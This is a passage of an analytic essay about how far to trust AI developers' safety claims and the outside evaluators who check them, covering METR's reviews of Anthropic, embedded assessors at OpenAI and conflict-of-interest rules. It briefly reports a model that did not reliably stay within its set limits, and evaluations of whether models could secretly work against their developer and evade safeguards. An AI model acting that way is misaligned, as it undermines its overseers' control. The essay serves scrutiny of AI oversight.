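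Finally, the developer can change the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reported that in June the company said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's reason was that a halt by one company would only change who leads.

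That argument may well be right. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, and a promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little protection. The rewrite did, however, give outsiders an argument to check, because it built the policy around risk reports in which the company explains why it thinks a model is safe enough.

### A weak survey in February

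In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined the argument and some unpublished material behind it. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

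METR's main complaint was about a survey in which Anthropic asked employees how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey was poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that accurate answers to questions like these are hard to get.

A small survey of a company's researchers can miss warning signs that a larger one would probably catch. Suppose 5% of the researchers have seen a model do work that ought to worry the company. A survey of 20 people has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰), while a survey of 100 has less than a 1% chance. The company could therefore honestly report that nobody in the small survey had seen anything worrying.

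Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as negative when it summarised the results. The error favoured the report's conclusion, but a careless mistake has an even chance of doing that, so this one isn't evidence of bias by itself.

METR raised a more important objection to the argument's logic, which was that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked that AI might greatly speed it up long before then. For example, a model could double a laboratory's speed without being able to replace any of its researchers.

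METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because more evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of them.

Anthropic had reached the right answer with weak evidence. It may have demanded less of the evidence because it liked the result, as the coffee drinkers in Kunda's review did. Or it may already have had good reasons to think the model was safe and taken little trouble over the survey. To tell which, we would need to know whether Anthropic would have accepted an equally small survey that gave an alarming answer.

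METR published its original review alongside an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. METR recommended reading the original review because it assesses what Anthropic first wrote.

### What Anthropic wrote in public and in private

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

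METR later read both this report and a private version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes serious.

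*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

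METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

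The statement that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold matched Anthropic's best guess of 1.97, but that figure is too close to two to support a confident answer. METR later estimated separately how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's figure was about as uncertain, there was a 46% chance that the true speed-up was more than twofold.

How a company should treat a 46% chance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a false alarm means a few weeks of unnecessary precautions, and a missed alarm would be ten times as bad. The company should then sound the alarm whenever the chance that it has crossed the line is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Anthropic publicly said which side of the line was more likely. An early warning system should instead depend on whether the company can rule out having crossed the line, and the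 private version suggests that Anthropic couldn't.

This is better evidence of bias than the missing survey answer. The same company wrote both versions from the same evidence, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why they differ. The public version left out the admission least convenient for Anthropic, and publishing that sentence probably wouldn't have helped a competitor. Turner and colleagues found something similar when they compared antidepressant trials in the regulator's files with the same trials in journals. But they had 74 trials, and this is one sentence, which someone may have cut just to shorten the report.

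If Anthropic was biased, the bias affected what it told the public and not what its researchers believed, since they wrote down their doubts. Exxon's scientists also understood more than their company said in public. In both cases, outsiders could learn this only from the private documents.

Anthropic sometimes volunteers bad news. In the same August report, it raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated chemical and biological risks, so that rating was wrong and the company revised it. This disclosure is evidence that Anthropic does not hide everything that embarrasses it.

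### How fast Anthropic was improving

METR also tried to measure the acceleration directly. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

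Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

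The result also depended on choices that a confidence interval does not capture. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two possible explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

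Overall, METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some of METR's own reasons for doubt. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But the figure could turn out too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

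METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, and that it does not yet do much research on its own.

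Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on how much of the acceleration counts towards it. At a rate of 1.9, each year brings an extra 0.9 years of progress, measured at the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that extra progress, or 0.72 years, its own speed-up is 1.72, which is below the threshold. If the overall rate is 3, the same calculation gives 2.6, which is well above it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Someone who read the same documents but counted only AI's share could reasonably disagree.

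Anthropic's own figures had been lower than METR's. It gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. The 1.7 has an innocent explanation, even though the lower figures make Anthropic look as if it was playing the problem down. METR says its own figure is higher because it included data on new models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished training between July and October.

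These unreleased models greatly affect what outsiders can work out. Thezvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos but has otherwise continued at the old rate. A careful outside expert with no stake could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion because the best evidence was inside the company.

### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but it writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to help its rivals go faster.

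METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even complete access to the evidence would not have settled every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to form them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster,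 which would increase the risks. He said the company was still weighing this tradeoff.

The safety argument for the redactions is serious. If AI is speeding up research in a dangerous way, publishing a recipe for it would be counterproductive. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy, and the redactions would look the same whichever reason mattered more, so we can infer very little from them about the company's motives.

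It is also unclear which conclusion Anthropic wanted from METR. A twofold speed-up suggested that the company might need stronger safeguards and that its August report had been too reassuring. But METR published this finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors might have welcomed news that the company was improving its product twice as fast as before.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's public tone soon changed. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cited a TechCrunch headline that Anthropic "warns that it's very close to RSI capability". Six days later, Amodei wrote in an essay that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. He and McCandlish had both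 seen evidence that their readers had not, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this change came from new results and how much from a greater willingness to discuss them.

### Twelve times as productive

Some Anthropic employees believed AI was helping them far more than any of these figures suggest. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to the Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

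METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for an individual is not the same as a gain for the company. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, half of it spent writing code, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast. The coding then takes 1 hour 40 minutes, but the meetings, planning and waiting for results still take 20 hours, so the project as a whole is only about 1.85 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed.

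Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar objection to an earlier figure, a reported fourfold gain in productivity. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and having no AI help but having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

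People also misjudge how much AI helps with the coding itself. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract.

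These programmers had no obvious stake in the answer. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had no stake in the programmers' work, were even further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by 38% or 39%. Since people without a stake make the same kind of mistake, inflated reports from Anthropic's staff are not evidence that their salaries or shares have affected their judgement.

The 2025 trial is out of date as a measurement of AI because the tools have improved enormously since then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI "accelerates" software developers. One can't correct the 12-fold figure by applying the trial's error to it, because the size of the error may have changed along with the tools. But the trial still shows that someone can finish a task with AI and be wrong about whether AI made it faster or slower.

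Counting the work people produce avoids this problem but creates others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as before, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, combined the eightfold figure with several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. Since they all worked for the same nonprofit, their disagreement has little to do with who pays them and shows how uncertain the evidence is.

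Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. The company published an eightfold figure in June, when a large number might impress investors, and a figure of less than two in August, when a large number might have triggered its own safeguards. The two figures measure different things and could both be true, though one would also expect this pattern from an interested party.

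METR, at least, applied a consistent standard. It distrusted both the reassuring answers to Anthropic's staff survey in February and the alarming results of the Slack polls in the autumn.

### When caution costs money

Developers sometimes hold back their own models, so their judgement is not always bent towards release. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber risk, and later shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the newer model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote that the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result.

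People usually give more weight to a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if others believe it. The Critical rating is only partly against OpenAI's interest. It obliges OpenAI to restrict the model, but it also signals to customers in the security business that the model is very powerful. The shelved release is more convincing, because no customer wants a model that ignores its limits.

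In Anthropic's essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and can't see when training begins. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt from this rule, and Anthropic decides which work that covers.

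According to the post, the delay also may not have cost Anthropic much. The company's existing products kept shipping on time, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news. Index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but nobody seems to have punished the company for it.

Even so, the author accepts that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had recently postponed training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the claim deserves more trust there than in an essay. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.

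Decisions like these show that a developer's stake does not always determine the outcome, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it affects closer calls. Suppose a developer releases any model that it thinks is at least 80% likely to be safe, and its stake makes it overestimate that chance by 20 percentage points. If the evidence makes a model 40% likely to be safe, the developer will put the chance at 60% and hold the model back, against its own interest. If the evidence makes another model 65% likely to be safe, the developer will put the chance at 85% and release it. An outsider who saw only the first decision would admire the developer's caution. To detect the bias, she would need to see the evidence on models that only just passed, which developers have the least reason to publicise.

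## Who checks AI developers, and what the checkers depend on

An outsider needs access inside the company to see the evidence on a model that only just passed. In September 2026 Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. They could see far more than someone who tests a finished model over the internet. But they can stay only as long as the company lets them, and most also need something else from it, such as fees, computing power, time or permission to publish.

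Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators feel they must be careful around the companies they assess, "because we want them to let us back in".

### A consulting firm with other business

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to supply its first embedded evaluators. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

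Accenture already had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to help other firms adopt Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A report that discouraged companies from using Claude would hurt that business even if the evaluators' fee were secure.

Anthropic announced the evaluation deal on 18 September. The same day, more than 100 researchers published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. The letter's first condition is that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, which seems to rule out Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that neither company's press release addressed the conflict.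 Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

Accenture has a stake in the whole AI industry looking safe. It announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar 2025 deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it doesn't need Anthropic in particular to succeed. But both partnerships pay off only if businesses trust AI enough to buy it.

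Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Few other sources could match the current funding, of which Anthropic's share alone is at least $200 million a year. When the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 2025 for better tests of AI capabilities, it expected each grant to be between $0.2 million and $5 million.

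### Nonprofits that take no fees

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it would fund its own work in an embedded evaluation role that Anthropic is discussing. But METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. It also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Kwak's work on banking regulators suggests that such ties matter, because people tend to adopt the views of those they know socially.

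Losing access to unreleased Claude models could hurt METR more than losing a fee would hurt Accenture. A charity that loses a donor can look for another, but only Anthropic can provide this access.

Developers can also influence what a nonprofit publishes. In 2025 OpenAI reviewed METR's account of how the company had assessed the risks of its gpt-oss models. The account had originally mentioned differences between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft when discussing whether OpenAI had followed METR's advice to set clearer criteria for its thresholds. METR (2025) says it removed this at OpenAI's request, because the company treats drafts as confidential, and that the review did not change its conclusions. The change was small, but readers lost some evidence about whether OpenAI acts on criticism.

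### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

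A short test can easily miss a rare failure. If a request gets past a model's safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, and an evaluator can make 200 attempts a day, she has a 55% chance of seeing it in four days (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰). The chance rises to 63% in five days and 98% in 20 days.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, says evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio could have refused, but the public would probably have learned less about Astra without the four-day test.

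The public knows about the missing day because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard sets out minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and states that an evaluator will often need at least 20 business days. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, for example if one of the developer's competitors owns a stake in it, or if anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. A checklist covers these conflicts and the conditions of the test. METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, were also early adopters.

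AEF-1 made it easy to see that SecureBio had too little time, but it couldn't make OpenAI provide more.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each agreement has different terms, and the blogger thezvi sets them out in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI decides which employees they can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but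 not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes strategic ignorance hard to expose. If an employee says a team cancelled a test because it feared the result, there will be no result for Apollo to find. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but might not be able to say what it was.

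METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the September letter in a personal capacity. The letter called for the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees". Two months later Transluce accepted much less, which fits Kokotajlo's view of who has the bargaining power.

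Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. Thezvi thinks this looks more like contract work than an assessment. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is presumably not desperate to please OpenAI, since it refused, but the episode shows how large a reward a developer can offer an assessor.

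Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a stake too. That matters little for the terms themselves, because readers can check them in the companies' announcements.

In OpenAI's defence, the assessors will see things outsiders almost never see, including source code, training data and unreleased models. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027. The company wrote that outside assessors can "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. For example, the assessors won't be able to read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

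Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right about that, the firings will make the evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

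### Old jobs, new jobs and donors

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that most of these evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, he traces the connections of the forum's twelve member organisations. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a philanthropic organisation, and now runs Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel about an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

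People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then published a second post, on its loopholes, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He objects that AEF-1 covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer, but not whether they did last month or hope to next month. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

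In one of Bak-Coleman's real examples, a member of the team METR sent to Anthropic in the autumn was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The team could still correctly answer "No" to AEF-1's question about working for both at once. The conflict is serious, because anyone hoping for a job has a reason not to annoy a potential employer. But Bak-Coleman's evidence is a link to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. We can't tell from the assessment's result whether the job talks mattered, because it is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred.

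Tom Cunningham, the economist who complained that his team at OpenAI was acting as the company's advocate, later joined METR. There he helped with a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. Someone who left with that complaint might be too hard on his former employer, so a good disclosure rule should cover old ties whether they are likely to bias an evaluator for or against the company.

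AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment continue. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman's last two objections are that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to put pressure on evaluators. The point about donors is fair, but it is hard to predict which way their interests would bias an evaluation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Yet some donors give money because they fear AI, and might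 welcome alarming results. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI made a complaint of this kind about a journalist whose fellowship was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Readers would therefore need to know donors' views on AI as well as their financial stakes.

The evaluators have some good safeguards for their independence. METR refuses AI companies' money, and under its conflict of interest policy, staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but it discloses this and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

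There are also few people to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked for a developer in the four years before METR's assessment of Anthropic, a period that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would exclude many of the people who best understand how companies build today's models.

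But Bloomfield's argument only justifies letting these people take part, not leaving their old jobs off the checklist. The PNAS rule that Bak-Coleman cites only requires disclosure. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to the company whose product is under discussion, or to a competitor, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee explain a company's systems while others write the conclusions.

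### Academics, rivals and governments

Academics get their salaries from universities, so they don't need a developer's fee. But according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically have access only to the public version of a model and rarely see its training data or code. An academic can therefore repeat a benchmark but can't check what a company left out of its risk report.

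Academics also need permission to probe a model in ways its owner might dislike. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) describes a workshop held that year where many speakers called for "safe harbors" to protect outside evaluators who test AI systems in good faith. Without such protection, a researcher who finds an embarrassing flaw may fear losing her account or being sued.

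*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models, and not only on who the evaluators are. Its example is Kenya's part in an international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya got access to the models through the exercise, but the public record doesn't show how long the access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. Without continued access, even an evaluator with no ties to any company may be unable to repeat a test later.

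Companies sometimes also pay for research on how outsiders should check them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a paper on how to give outsiders secure access to AI models and disclosed that Google supported the project (RUSI, 2026). The paper may be sound, but Google would have to follow any rules that came out of it.

Rival developers have the skills, staff and computers that academics lack. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A rival has a stake in finding faults, so it is likely to look hard for them, but its findings are also open to doubt. If each company expects the other to test its next model, both may soften their criticism. Developers are also especially reluctant to show unreleased work to rivals, so such tests are unlikely to go as deep as embedded evaluation could.

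The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". That wording leaves open who decides when they are appropriate, and at present the developers mostly decide.

Governments can pay for their own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute often gets access to models before launch. In December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The test, a simulated company network, had taken five months to build. The institute admitted the speed of progress had surprised it, and called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Public money also pays for outside help, such as from a group including SecureBio that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission test for biological and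 other threats.

A government checker may still depend on politicians who want its country's AI companies to succeed. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "self-policing" and doesn't want to slow the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it harder for American agencies to act independently. It proposes that private auditors do the testing under government oversight.

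### Which remedy removes which dependence

Pooled funding would make it harder for a developer to punish an unfavourable report by withholding a fee. In the federation's plan, AI companies would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and help finance them. But paying would be optional, so a company that disliked the results might be able to leave. Whoever distributes the pooled money would also become the auditors' new paymaster. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate questions.

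Pooled funding would change little for METR, which takes no fees and mainly needs access. It would make more difference to Accenture, but Accenture would still have its consulting business with Anthropic.

Under the federation's plan, the clearinghouse would also assign auditors to companies, so an auditor couldn't win business by being lenient. Gujarat's pollution auditors became far more honest under a similar arrangement, although random assignment was only one part of that reform. Assignment works best when there are many competent auditors, but only a few organisations can test an advanced model for signs of deception. If the clearinghouse excluded every organisation with a conflict of interest, it might have none left to assign.

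A legal right of access would do more to address the fear that worried Bauer-Kahan, because a developer couldn't shut out a critic. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission some powers to examine models. A draft of more detailed rules, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed in April, specifies that these powers include access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), to the computers it runs on, and to everything the developer's own employees can use. An evaluator working for the Commission would depend on it, not the developer, for its next job. Access rights also need to cover time, because having only four days would limit an evaluation even with complete access.

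Mandatory audits, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, address a different problem by preventing developers from declining to be audited. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can also stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out assessments only because the law requires them. Gujarat's audits were mandatory from the start, and many of them were fabricated. A mandate increases demand for auditors, and if developers can still choose their own, many may choose lenient ones.

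California has taken a smaller step, with two new laws that set standards for auditing organisations and create a register of evaluators. A register is more useful if dishonest or careless evaluators can be removed from it, as the nonprofit Partnership on AI recommends for professional associations of AI auditors.

Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its point of view. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests replacing them periodically, which would reduce that risk. But new evaluators depend more on the company's staff to explain its systems until they learn how those systems work.

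Even with all these changes, evaluators could still hope for a job at the company they assess. A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after assessing it would help, but evaluators would want compensation for giving up such well-paid jobs, and some of the best might join a developer straight away instead.

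## How far to discount an expert who has a stake

A reader who ignored every AI expert with a stake would have hardly anyone left to learn from, so she needs a way to decide how much a stake should lower her trust.

An expert's pay can be a good reason to give his claims less weight, but how much less depends on what he would have said if the facts had been different. People who quote Sinclair against an AI company can easily confuse this argument with an invalid one, that the expert is wrong because he is paid. His pay has no effect on whether the product is safe.

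### Explaining an error before finding one

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis mocked a common form of it in a 1941 essay. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father argues, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man. The boy concludes that he need never refute anyone, since he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain what made them so foolish.

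Lewis also imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't confirm it by studying the man's character and has to check the sums. Lewis's rule was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong". He also pointed out that both sides in a dispute can explain away the other's view by its motives, so such explanations can't settle it.

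The rule works well for arguments that readers can check. If the battery engineer publishes her data and calculations, her salary has no bearing on whether the calculations are right. But if she only signs a statement, readers have to take her word for it, so any reason to doubt her matters. Most real cases involve both. A developer's risk report contains arguments that anyone can examine, but readers must trust the developer not to have left out unfavourable evidence.

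### What a layperson can go on

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone should choose between experts who disagree when they can't check the experts' work. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate even if she can't follow the technical points. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But a well-coached speaker can also sound quick and confident, so she has to draw that conclusion carefully.

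An outsider can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Goldman says that when only one of two rival experts has a clear bias, a layperson with no other evidence should trust the other expert more. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for a layperson to spot, because the experts who could point it out have it too.

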